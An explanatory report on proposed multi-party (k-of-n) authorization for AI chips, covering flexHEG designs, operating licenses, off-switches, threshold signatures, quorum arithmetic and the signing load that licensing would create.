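# Multi-party authorization in proposed on-chip AI governance mechanisms

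## What it would mean for several governments to control an AI chip

Multi-party authorization is a rule that an action needs approval from more than one party. Companies use it for large payments. In AI governance, the phrase refers to proposals to build such a rule into the chips that train and run large AI models. Several governments, or governments together with other bodies, would hold the power to approve. No multi-government system of this kind is known to exist, and the most detailed designs date only from 2024 and 2025.

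Suppose a company wants to train a very large model on 100,000 chips in one data center. Five governments have agreed that a run of this size needs approval from four of them. The company tells each government how much computation the run will use, what sort of model it will produce, and which safety tests will happen along the way. Four governments send back digital approvals and the fifth declines. The company loads the four approvals onto its chips, the chips check them, and training starts. With only three approvals, the run would not start, even if the company and its own government wanted it to.

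*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that need several states' approval before a large new training run. It presents them as an option if milder measures have failed to defuse the rivalry between states. The voting rule is usually called k-of-n approval, meaning that an action is authorized once any k of n named approvers have signed it. In a hypothetical arrangement that requires signatures from any four of five approvers, k is four and n is five.

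### Chips, keys and signatures

Here, an AI chip is a data-center processor, such as a GPU (graphics processing unit), that developers use to train or run large AI models. The term excludes phone and laptop processors, and most of the proposals don't cover consumer hardware. AI chips attract attention because they are physical objects that must be manufactured, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. Very few factories can make the best chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few companies dominate the supply chain (Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication, ASML in manufacturing equipment). It also cites an estimate that high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect little else.

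The approvals rely on public-key cryptography. Each government would generate two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. It can use the private key to compute a digital signature for any message, such as "this training run may proceed on these chips until 1 March". Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from the holder of the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. If the cryptography is sound, it is not practical to forge a signature using the public key. The chip can therefore check approvals without holding any private keys. It needs only the governments' public keys, stored where the chip's owner cannot replace them, and a short program that counts valid signatures.

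Firmware is the low-level code that makes a device function. Many devices already have a feature called secure boot, which stops firmware from running unless it carries the manufacturer's signature, so a single party authorizes it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives everyday examples of on-chip controls, including the mechanism that keeps unauthorized apps off an iPhone and the security module that some multiplayer games use to prevent cheating.

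A chip can also sign statements about its identity, firmware or activity, using its own private key, which is sealed so that even the chip's owner cannot read it. Such a statement is called an attestation. According to CNAS, Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. In the training-run example, the governments use their signatures to authorize what the chips may do, and the chips' attestations give them some evidence of what happened afterwards.

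### The flexHEG design

The most developed of these proposals is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Three reports from April 2025 describe it most fully. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, commissioned all three, and Petrie and colleagues wrote the overview.

The design seals the AI chip, all of its memory, and an auxiliary processor called the guarantee processor inside a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect, encrypt, and block the data and instructions going in and out. If the enclosure detects an attempt to open or probe it, it wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs attestations. Designers could also have it destroy the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee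 processor so that nobody could set it off remotely. Whether any enclosure can withstand a determined state is an open question.

A single chip performs only a small part of a large training run, so the guarantee processors have to work together. Each one would attach a signed receipt to the intermediate results it passes on, recording how much computation went into them, usually in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Other guarantee processors would add up the receipts, counting each piece of work only once. The system could then certify a statement such as "this model took less than X FLOP to train" without disclosing the exact figure or anything about the model's design. Rival states and companies want this confidentiality because ordinary inspection would expose the secrets they are competing over.

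The word "flexible" refers to the firmware. Nobody knows which rules for AI will make sense in five years, so the guarantee processor would run general-purpose code that can be replaced with the right combination of signatures. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install an update every three months or stop working, and that this interval could be changed. They also want the whole design to be open source, because a state that cannot inspect it has little reason to believe it contains no back door.

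A guarantee processor could go in several places. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second report in the set, expect building it into the AI chip or its circuit board to give the best security, but estimate that such hardware would take roughly 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development. For outside developers, they favor modifying the network interface controller, which handles traffic between a server and the rest of the cluster. This controller already sits on the main data path, and data center operators can swap it for another manufacturer's version.

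### Four ways to configure the same hardware

How much power outsiders gain depends on how the chip is configured. In verification-only mode, they gain very little. The chip's user makes a claim about past or present work, the hardware certifies it, and a government or other verifier receives the result. Users know what they are certifying and can decline, though declining may have consequences. The chip does not block forbidden work. The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes an international agreement on this basis that is enforced politically. A state that breaks the norms, or stops proving that it keeps them, can expect the others to retaliate and perhaps to stop complying themselves. Even updates can be voluntary, because each attestation identifies the set of guarantees it refers to.

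An owner could go further and make a binding commitment by locking its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed period. It could not undo the lock early, and it could prove to others that the lock was on. Two rival developers, or two states, might each agree to do this if the other does, with no outside body writing the rules. Someone has to go first, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties take turns, each locking a portion of its chips at a time. They could also promise to renew well before the old commitment expires, so that the others would have warning if one intended to leave.

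Under an enforced ruleset, the guarantee processor automatically applies the same rules on every chip that carries them and blocks work that would break them. The rules might cap training computation or require certain safety tests during training. In an international version, changing the rules would require signatures from all or a large share of the participating states, so a government could not leave the arrangement quickly by rewriting the rules on its own chips. It could still leave slowly by making chips without the mechanism, if it had the factories, but the delay would give other states time to react.

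An operating license is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip will not do some or all kinds of work. If licenses are discretionary, the issuer decides case by case and can treat one user differently from another. This is useful when the chip cannot detect the relevant facts, such as a failed audit or a stolen shipment, but it is also the configuration most open to abuse. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a "stop" command, so the only reliable off-switch is a license that lapses unless someone renews it.

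Designers could soften the effect of a lapsed ruleset or license with a baseline ruleset, a restricted set of computations that the chip always permits. It might let small clusters of chips keep working, or let chips run particular models that the authorities have already signed as safe.

### Three decisions, and the trouble with one keyholder

Shared approval matters little when the hardware only verifies claims. It becomes central once outsiders can stop a chip or inspect records of its past use, and it could apply to three decisions. The first is issuing licenses, either for a specific training run or for a chip's general operation. The second is changing the rules, which in practice means signing new firmware or a new ruleset. The third is opening usage records, the logs or receipts that show what a chip has computed. Petrie and Aarne describe logs that stay on the owner's premises and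 are disclosed only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Requiring several signatures to open these logs would extend shared approval from granting permission to releasing information.

The simplest alternative in each case is to give the key to one party. In the licensing scheme that CNAS outlined, the chip's manufacturer or a regulator issues the renewals. That may be all a government wants for enforcing its own export controls, but it is close to unusable between rival states. A government that alone could renew licenses could shut down another country's data centers during a trade dispute or a war. If it alone could sign rule changes, it could write rules that held back its competitors, and sole access to the records would put it in a very good position to spy on other countries. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some configurations would give the governments in control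 a great deal of power, which they could use for their own interests instead of the agreed security goals.

Governments that distrust each other in this way would ordinarily turn to a neutral third party. Petrie and colleagues observe that the major powers would have extreme difficulty finding one they all trusted, and propose using the hardware instead. But if the hardware's firmware can be updated, the governments still have to trust whoever signs the updates. Requiring signatures from several mutually suspicious governments is meant to address this remaining problem. It also protects against key theft, because a thief who steals one government's key gets only one of the four required votes, whereas a thief who steals a sole keyholder's key could approve updates alone.

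In an early paper on the idea, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) observed that multiparty control both spreads and concentrates power. No single actor can launch something with enormous consequences for everyone else, but any party with a veto can block progress, even progress the others badly want. They also noted that voters need to know enough about a training run to judge it, yet the details may be trade secrets or even more sensitive information. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a claim without revealing the data behind it, might help, but they left that to future research.

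### Where the proposals came from

Two think-tank reports brought licensing into discussion in January 2024. The CNAS report estimated that leading firms could build adequate security for on-chip governance in 18 months to four years. The other report was by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, whom O'Gara and colleagues credit with proposing licensing for AI governance. In the RAND scheme, a chip meters its own use, for example by counting clock cycles, and slows down or stops when the licensed amount runs out.

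The idea of sharing the keys among several parties entered the discussion a month later, when Sastry and colleagues imagined dividing control over the "start switch" for risky training runs through digital votes and vetoes. Chips would process a workload only if all parties had signed it. Possible keyholders included government regulators, independent auditors and an international body. As a precedent, the researchers cited permissive action links, devices that require more than one authorized person to unlock a nuclear weapon. The comparison is imperfect because those people normally answer to the same government, whereas the parties to an AI agreement might be adversaries. Sastry and colleagues called the proposal speculative and thought that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

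*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo, introduced FlexHEG in August 2024. It was based on a concept by David "davidad" Dalrymple, a researcher at ARIA. The original design was very ambitious. Chips would enforce a set of rules agreed among many parties, entirely on the device, with bug-free software and a tamper-proof casing. The memo's list of possible self-destruct mechanisms included nanothermite, an incendiary material. Since the chip would do all the checking itself, it would not need to report to anyone, and the system would not need inspectors or a register of chip owners. The rules would also limit what future rules could contain, so that no later majority could turn the system into a surveillance tool.

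*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report published the same month, specified that each firmware update would need signatures from k of n authorized parties. Petrie and colleagues worried that compulsory updates might force users to accept ever more restrictive rules, and offered the signature quorum and a permanent baseline ruleset as protections.

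By April 2025 the same four people, Dalrymple among them, had concluded that key parts of the original vision were probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot detect some of what governments care about. A computation that searches for software vulnerabilities looks the same whether its owner means to repair or exploit them, and nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough for a processor to test for it automatically when someone is trying to cheat. If such questions cannot be resolved on the chip alone, some information has to leave it. It would also be unreasonable to assume that a new and barely deployed technology had no flaws, so early devices would need occasional physical inspection. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, which would bring back the register of owners and locations that the memo's design was supposed to make unnecessary.

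The limits on future rules also had problems. To enforce them, engineers would have to write a formal definition of a term like "back door" or "phoning home", then build it into a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. Even if they managed it, the governments setting the rules might decline to restrict themselves. States might also see a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty, and such a ruleset might be less stable than an agreement based on verification.

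The 2025 reports treat a multilateral ruleset as one configuration among several. For those who mainly want to preserve the privacy of the original vision, Petrie and colleagues now recommend verification, perhaps with binding commitments, but no forced updates. This is a considerable retreat from control of chips by a committee of governments, though they keep that option for more dangerous circumstances.

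Engineering work has lagged behind the policy ideas. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on a 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, listed systems for issuing licenses through several parties among the questions that still needed research. Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that the hardware mechanisms in AI policy proposals "remain largely unexamined from an engineering perspective".

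## How a chip checks that enough approvers have signed

The step in which a chip counts approvals is simple. Petrie and Aarne write it out in full in about two dozen lines of pseudocode. Their version is for firmware updates, but the same steps would work for a license or a request to open usage records.

The program has four inputs: the new firmware file, a list of signatures with a name attached to each, the chip's stored list of approvers and their public keys, and k, the number of approvals required. It first computes a hash of the firmware, a 256-bit fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Then it goes through the signatures one at a time, skipping any name that is not on the stored list or that it has already counted. For each remaining signature, it uses the approver's stored public key to test whether the signature matches the fingerprint, and adds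 the name to the tally if it does. The program accepts the update when the tally reaches k, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

Suppose the approvers are Brazil, China, the European Union, India and the United States, and k is three. A data center operator submits seven signatures. The first comes from the United States and is valid, so the tally is one. The second is a copy of the first, so the program skips it. The third comes from Canada, which is not an approver, so it doesn't count. The fourth is a genuine signature from China, but China signed last week's draft, which has a different fingerprint, so the test fails. India's signature brings the tally to two, and the European Union's brings it to three. The chip then accepts the update without reading Brazil's signature. The order of the signatures affects how many the chip has to check, but not the result.

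The operator can gather the signatures by any route, including a memory stick carried into a building with no internet connection, because a tampered signature will fail the test. The program outputs only yes or no, so if the governments want proof of who approved an update, someone has to keep the signatures.

The rule against counting a name twice also depends on the stored list giving each name a different public key. If two names had the same key, whoever held the matching private key would have two votes. The Update Framework, an open specification for securing software updates, prevents this by using a hash of each key as its identifier, so the same key cannot be listed under two names.

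### What the count leaves out

A successful count proves that at least k approvers signed this exact file at some point, but not that they still want anyone to use it. Suppose the five governments approve version 6 of the firmware in March, discover a security hole, and approve a repaired version 7 in June. The March signatures are still mathematically valid, so an owner who wanted to exploit the hole could reinstall version 6. To prevent this, the chip needs rollback protection, which means recording the latest version number in memory that the owner cannot reset and refusing anything older.

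An attacker who controls a device's connection to the outside world can also withhold new files and leave it running old ones, without stealing any keys. The Update Framework calls this a freeze attack and limits it by putting an expiry date in the signed file, which the device compares with the time at which the update began. This defense is harder to implement on an AI chip, because the attacker may be the chip's owner, who is well placed to tamper with its clock. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a secure clock, or a counter of processor cycles, inside the guarantee processor.

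The firmware file can include the version number and expiry date. The fingerprint then covers both, so editing either one invalidates the signatures. But the counting program doesn't check the version number or expiry date, so other code has to enforce them.

The check also does not depend on which chip runs it. In the pseudocode, the approvers sign only the fingerprint of the firmware, so their signatures work on every chip that stores the same list. This is convenient for a ruleset meant to apply everywhere, but it would be a serious flaw in a license covering one training run, since the operator could copy the license to a second data center or use it again next month. Such a license has to identify the chips it covers and contain something that prevents reuse, such as a nonce (a random number that the chip has just generated).

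### The arithmetic of approving and blocking

If an action needs k signatures from n approvers with one vote each, and b of them refuse, n − b might still sign. The action fails when n − b is less than k, so the smallest number of approvers who can block it by withholding their signatures is n − k + 1. This is called the blocking group. Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes a state needs to block new rules alone at n − k, which is one too few. With five approvers and k at three, two refusals still leave three willing signers, which is enough to approve the action.

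The sizes of the smallest approving group and the smallest blocking group always add up to n + 1. Raising k by one means that approval takes one more signature and blocking takes one fewer refusal, so changing k cannot make both harder. The table applies this to licenses, assuming that a chip stops when its license lapses.

| Signatures required | Who can license a chip | Who can shut it off by refusing |
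|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Any one approver | Only all five together |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three |
| 5 of 5 | Only all five together | Any one approver |

If five governments can sign and a chip requires only one signature, no government can have its data centers switched off by the others. Each can always sign for its own chips, so a shutdown needs the consent of all five. Aarne and Petrie suggest this arrangement for discretionary licenses, with a signature from any one of a set of major states being enough. If chips required all five signatures, any one government could stop every chip in the system by withholding its signature.

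Ansari describes stricter proposals, in which a license needs approval from all or a majority of a defined set of governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls multisignature control of training runs "akin to distributing a veto". That is accurate only when every approver must sign. Under a three-of-five rule, no government has a veto, because three can approve a license even if the other two object.

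A high k protects chip owners when the signatures are for rule changes. If governments refuse to sign new firmware, the chips keep running the old firmware, at least until it expires. If governments refuse to sign a license, however, the chips stop, so a high k puts owners at greater risk of a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie are therefore consistent in favoring unanimity for rule changes while suggesting that one signature might be enough for a license.

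In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) considers an attacker who permanently disables the chips by destroying every licensing key. Under k-of-n approval, destroying n − k + 1 keys would be enough. Under a five-of-five rule, a fire that destroyed one government's only copy of its key would permanently disable the chips. Backups in several places reduce this risk, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

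Any two groups of k approvers share at least 2k − n members, which is another reason to set k above half of n for rule changes. With three of five, the groups share at least one government, so two contradictory updates cannot both pass unless some government signs both. With two of five, one pair of governments could approve one ruleset while a different pair approved another, and chips in different countries would then follow different rules. Even with an overlap, a government might secretly sign both updates. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a separate guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and could not produce two signatures with conflicting numbers. They leave the details to further research.

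### Separate signatures or one joint signature

The pseudocode uses the simplest construction, in which each approver has its own key pair and the chip checks k separate signatures. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, call this the "trivial" scheme and note that it is widely used, for example in Bitcoin transactions that need several signers. It reveals exactly who signed. In their example, a bank transfer needs approval from three of five executives, and if it turns out to be fraudulent, the signatures identify the three who authorized it. Governments sharing control of AI chips would often want the same accountability.

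The drawback is that the work of checking grows with k. This hardly matters for a firmware update every few months. It could matter more in Petrie's off-switch, which would spread up to about 10,000 small circuits across each chip, each checking licenses independently. Requiring three signatures would triple the number of checks in each circuit.

A threshold signature avoids the extra work by giving each approver a share of a single private key. Any k approvers can jointly produce one signature, which the chip checks against one public key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies such a scheme. It depends on Shamir secret sharing, which hides the key in a curve. If k is three, the curve is f(x) = s + ax + bx², where s is the private key and a and b are random. The five approvers receive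 f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5). Three points determine the curve, but two are compatible with every possible value of s, so two approvers who pool their shares learn nothing about the key.

As a toy example, let s = 7, a = 2 and b = 1. The shares f(1), f(2) and f(3) are 10, 15 and 22. For these three approvers, s always equals 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), which here is 30 − 45 + 22 = 7. (Real keys have more than 70 digits, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number.)

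Nobody should compute that sum, because whoever did would have the whole key. The type of signature that FROST produces uses the private key only in additions and multiplications, so each approver can multiply its share by its own multiplier (3, −3 or 1 in the example), compute a fragment of the signature from the result, and send only the fragment. The fragments add up to a valid signature. This takes two rounds of messages, one to exchange commitments to fresh random numbers and one to return the fragments, normally through a coordinator who combines them.

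The chip can verify that enough shares went into the finished signature, but not whose they were. Boneh and Komlo point out that such a signature can conceal even the value of k. A government could therefore approve a training run and later deny having done so, although the coordinator would know better. The secrecy also creates a worse problem, because any k shareholders could rebuild the private key and give it to one member of the group, who could then sign alone indefinitely without the chip detecting it. Shareholders in a separate-signature scheme could also hand over their private keys, but the resulting approvals would still be attributed to them.

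The simplest way to create the shares is for a dealer to generate the key and distribute them, but the governments don't want any one party to hold the whole key, as the dealer would for a while. Alternatively, the approvers can generate the key jointly so that nobody ever sees all of it. Connolly and colleagues leave key generation outside their specification, apart from an appendix on the dealer method.

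Boneh and Komlo offer a compromise in which the signature hides the signers from the public, but anyone with a tracing key can identify them. Several parties could share the tracing key. In the general version, the approvers encrypt a set of ordinary named signatures and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted contents are valid. The scheme might suit governments that want to hold one another to account without publicizing every vote, but the chip would need more complicated verification code.

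Petrie and Aarne want signatures that would resist attacks by quantum computers, which FROST's would not. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (2026) presents the first threshold scheme fully compatible with ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature standard. The scheme keeps average communication below one megabyte per party for up to six parties. That is enough for five governments but not for a large membership. Standardization is at an early stage. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) invited proposals on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The call requires jointly produced versions of NIST's standard signatures to pass the ordinary verification check, so a chip that can already verify such signatures would need no new code. NIST held a third round of preview talks in September and October 2026, and planned to confirm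 deadlines for full submissions after those talks.

### Separate locks

Both kinds of signature rely on one program running on one processor. A back door in that processor could bypass the check, however many signatures it requires. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider having two rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could then trust the result without trusting the other's processor. In Aarne and Petrie's illustrative figures, this raises the security overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

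If each processor also checked its own bloc's key, the chip would run only if both checks passed. Anyone who could see which check failed would know which bloc had refused. But this design can only enforce unanimous approval. A rule requiring approval from three of five governments would need an extra circuit to count approvals, and all five governments would have to trust that circuit. Even with two processors, both blocs have to trust whatever compares the outputs, and Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They add that extra processors could make sabotage easier, since one compromised processor might be enough to stop the chip.

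### Replacing a lost or expelled keyholder

Over the life of a chip, some government will probably lose a key, leave the agreement or be thrown out. With separate signatures, the others then have to change the list of keys stored on every chip. The Update Framework requires a new list to have enough signatures under the old list's rule and enough under its own. If the old list requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the update needs signatures from at least two keys on the old list and three on the new one. The old keys' signatures show that the change is legitimate, and the new keys' signatures show that the incoming keyholders can sign, which guards against locking everybody out by mistake.

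Each new list must also have a version number exactly one higher than the last. A chip that has spent two years in a warehouse can then work through the intermediate lists in order, checking each against the one before. Until it does, it still accepts signatures from the old approvers, including any that the others have since removed.

With a joint signature, the chip cannot detect changes to the group of approvers. Blockchain Commons' developer guide *Refreshing FROST Shares* explains that a group can restore a lost share, admit a member or exclude one while keeping the same public key, but that this takes at least a threshold of the participants, and sometimes all of them. This would be an advantage for Petrie's off-switch, whose public keys are permanently wired into the circuit, so nobody could edit a list of approvers after manufacture.

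Expelling a government works only if enough of the remaining members delete their old shares, and they have to trust one another to do so. The refreshed shares lie on a new curve, but the old curve still gives the same private key. Under a three-of-five rule, an expelled government that kept its old share could go on signing with two others that had secretly kept theirs. Brandão and Peralta require applicants to discuss how they would remove or replace corrupted parties, but not to supply a working mechanism.

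With separate locks, replacing a key depends on who controls its lock. A bloc that could update its own processor could change its key without the others' approval, but the others could not remove that bloc. If its public key were built into the hardware and the bloc lost the matching private key, the chip might need new hardware.

### The quorum that can rewrite the quorum

An update can change the list of approvers and the number k. Petrie and Aarne present this as a useful feature, since membership and voting rules will need to evolve. But under a three-of-five rule, any three governments can also sign an update that removes the other two or reduces k to one. The Update Framework's double-signature procedure would not stop them, because the three would satisfy the old rule and choose the new keys themselves.

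A high threshold for one decision therefore gives little protection if fewer signatures are enough to change the firmware. Suppose opening usage records takes all five signatures but updating the firmware takes three. Three governments that want the records can install firmware that requires only three signatures to open them. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for whole-system updates and a smaller majority for adjusting settings within a fixed range. This works only if the smaller majority cannot change the thresholds, the list of approvers or the code that enforces the range.

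Requiring unanimity to change the list of approvers would protect every member from expulsion, but one lost key would then freeze the list permanently. A rule that lets four of five members replace a lost key also lets them expel a government that still has its key and objects. In both cases one signature is missing, so the chip cannot distinguish them.

Designers could instead put the list of approvers in code that no update can change, but this has the same drawback as permanent limits on future rules. If the list stays updatable, thieves who obtained enough keys could remove the legitimate approvers. The Update Framework treats safe recovery from a theft on that scale as nearly impossible and advises distributing new keys through a separate channel. For a sealed AI chip, that could mean replacing the hardware.

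## Operating licenses that need several signatures

Governments sharing control of AI chips might change the rules a few times a year and open usage records less often. But they would have to attend to licenses constantly, because the only dependable way to switch off a distant chip is to stop renewing its license to run.

An owner can block a stop order, perhaps by unplugging a network cable, no matter how many governments have signed it. Petrie, in the off-switch paper, adds that the governments might not know where the chips were, and that physical shielding could keep signals out. An expiring license removes the benefit of blocking messages, because an owner who cuts off the chips also cuts off their renewals. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver must hold down to keep the brakes off. Licensing requires a great deal of routine work, because every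 chip needs renewals for as long as it operates, whereas a stop order would concern a few chips in an emergency.

### From random number to halt

Petrie's design would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block controls an essential function, such as addition or routing data left or right. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the function it controls does not work.

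To enable the logic it controls, each block on the chip generates a random 128-bit nonce. A controller on the chip collects the nonces and passes them to the chip's owner, who sends them to whoever authorizes the chip's use. If the authorizer agrees, it signs each nonce with its private key to produce a license. The owner returns the licenses to the chip, where each block checks its own against a public key built into the circuit. If the license is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance and switches on the logic. Each operation then subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the logic halts until the block receives a license for a new nonce. With several approvers, a block would need k valid signatures on its nonce before adding to its allowance.

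The owner handles all of these messages but cannot gain by copying them, because a used license matches an old nonce. Petrie puts the chance of a new nonce repeating any earlier one at about 1 in 10²⁵. The allowance also disappears when the chip loses power, so a thief who unplugs a chip needs new licenses immediately.

Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates with four transistors each, and Petrie rounds the total for the whole block to about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Using this many blocks defends against physical attack, because the chip still malfunctions if an attacker defeats only one. Petrie concedes that operators of data centers with no internet connection may dislike the arrangement. Each round sends roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces out of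 the chip, and an operator cannot easily tell random numbers from encrypted secrets.

The paper's scope excludes how the authorizers reach their decisions. Its examples of authorizers are domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement, and it leaves approval by several independent parties to future work. Its threat analysis includes a quorum, but only as protection against stolen keys.

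Adding more approvers would complicate parts of the design. Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block so that one flaw cannot unlock the whole chip. One kind replaces the public key with a secret that the block and the authorizer both hold. If five governments held the same secret, any of them could approve alone, so each would need its own secret in every such block. Ansari rates off-switches as requiring research and development, and multiparty control of training runs one grade lower, as "speculative", because no prototype exists. Unanswered questions include what happens when a signatory doesn't respond and how much delay the approvals would add.

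### The faster version, in firmware

An off-switch built into the circuits can only protect future chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, earlier proposed a simpler mechanism called offline licensing, which manufacturers could add to some existing chips with a firmware update. Public documentation suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, but accepted that physical attacks could defeat the mechanism.

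Here a license is a small file containing a chip's device ID, a license number and a number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows a quadrillion cycles (10¹⁵), which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the device ID matches its own, and rejects the license unless its number is higher than the last one it used. It then records the new number and starts counting down.

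These licenses don't depend on a fresh nonce, so a regulator can issue them in advance, and the chip's owner could hoard them in case approvals stop. Petrie proposes requiring an attestation that the chip has used its old licenses before issuing more. Recording each used license also takes permanent memory, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each license used one of 100 bits, a chip with a five-year life could accept a new one only about every 18 days. Petrie suggests issuing larger licenses, or going back to nonces if a chip has no suitable memory.

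Petrie proposes that several regulators sign each license, or perhaps a fraction of them such as two-thirds, to limit the damage from a leaked key. The regulators' public keys would be stored in firmware that the chip manufacturer signs. The manufacturer, or a government able to compel it, could therefore bypass this k-of-n approval by releasing new firmware with different keys or a lower threshold. Rival states would gain little from a five-party license if one American company could change the list of parties. The off-switch avoids this problem because its keys are part of the circuit.

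The two think-tank reports of January 2024 had described licensing in more general terms. In the CNAS version, a dedicated security module blocks the chip unless both its firmware and its license are up to date. Owners might lose their licenses, for example, if they acquired a chip in violation of export controls or refused a legally required check. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the meter in the RAND version could count energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory instead of clock cycles, and that an expired license could restrict only one function. According to Ansari, RAND's chips would fall back to 1% of their performance when a license expired. At that rate, 100,000 unlicensed chips would have the capacity of 1,000 licensed ones, which is still useful for small jobs.

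A follow-up working paper, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), also notes that creating a license could require agreement from several governments and companies. It does not advocate "an at-will remote shutdown capability" and says that offline licensing does not imply one. Approvers cannot recall a license once the chip has accepted it, but if licenses last only a day, refusing to renew one would affect the owner in nearly the same way as a remote shutdown.

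### What the signers would be agreeing to

A license could cover everything a chip does. To sign one, the approvers would need to know which chip it was for, who had it, where it was, and whether the owner had broken any rules. Petrie suggests that an application might state the owner, purpose and location. The approvers would not have to know anything about the owner's models, so trade secrets would be fairly safe and this type of license would be the easiest to review. It would also give the approvers the most power over the owner, because a refusal would stop weather simulations and customer service along with dangerous training, unless the chip had a baseline ruleset to fall back on.

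Another possibility is to require a license only for work above a compute threshold. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer might qualify by passing an audit, and most users would never need to apply. The approvers would have to know about the developer's safety practices and plans. It would be harder for the hardware to recognize when a job crosses the threshold. Clock cycles don't help, since a chip uses them at the same rate whatever it is computing. Some of RAND's other meters would give better hints. For example, heavy traffic between chips suggests a large distributed job. A flexHEG could go further by adding up signed receipts from many chips.

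Even an accurate count could mislead the approvers, because a developer might train several smaller models separately, each under the limit, and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues propose that developers report basic facts about all their training runs, so that a regulator can check for a suspicious number of similar runs happening at once. Ansari lists further gaps, including fine-tuning an existing model and transferring abilities from a large model to a new one. An approver would therefore need to know which earlier models a model was derived from, as well as the size of its latest training run.

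The narrowest license would cover one named training run. The governments in the earlier example, deciding whether a company could train a model on 100,000 chips, would want to know the amount of computation, the data, the training method and the planned safety tests, and would need some assurance that the chips would run what the application described. They might sign a fingerprint of the training code, which the guarantee processor could compare with the code the chip loaded. But they couldn't tell from the fingerprint what the code does, so someone they trust would have to inspect the code first. Developers adjust settings and restart from saved copies during long runs, so the license would have to permit a range of changes. Otherwise, the company would need new signatures every few days.

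Petrie leaves this kind of license, restricted to particular model weights or approved workloads, to future versions of the off-switch. Governments may want it sooner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four require an authority's approval before training, and three include offline licensing through firmware, but only one has both. The other three that require approval include some form of kill switch. Treaty drafters evidently like approving individual runs, but few have connected that approval to a license that the chip would check.

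### Two billion licenses a day

To calculate the chance of a repeated nonce, Petrie assumed 1,000 security blocks per chip, a million chips, and two licenses per block per day. That is 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. If every approver signs every license, each has to keep up that rate. Under a three-of-five rule they could share the work, but each government would still average nearly 14,000 signatures a second.

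These assumptions are modest. Petrie gives a five-year total of 36 trillion licenses, but the stated figures multiply to 3.65 trillion. The larger total would be consistent with 10,000 blocks per chip, the number used for the area estimate, and would raise the load to about 230,000 licenses a second. The mistake makes no practical difference to the safety of the nonces, but a signer would certainly notice the higher load.

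A million chips is also a small part of the world's supply. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts total capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. If 20.2 million chips had 1,000 blocks each, every approver that signed for all of them would have to produce about 470,000 signatures a second.

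Computers can sign licenses at this rate. A single core of an ordinary server can produce tens of thousands of signatures a second, though the hardened devices that protect valuable keys are often slower. With a joint threshold signature, each block would check one signature instead of several, but the governments' machines would have to cooperate on every license, which is unattractive when licenses are issued so often.

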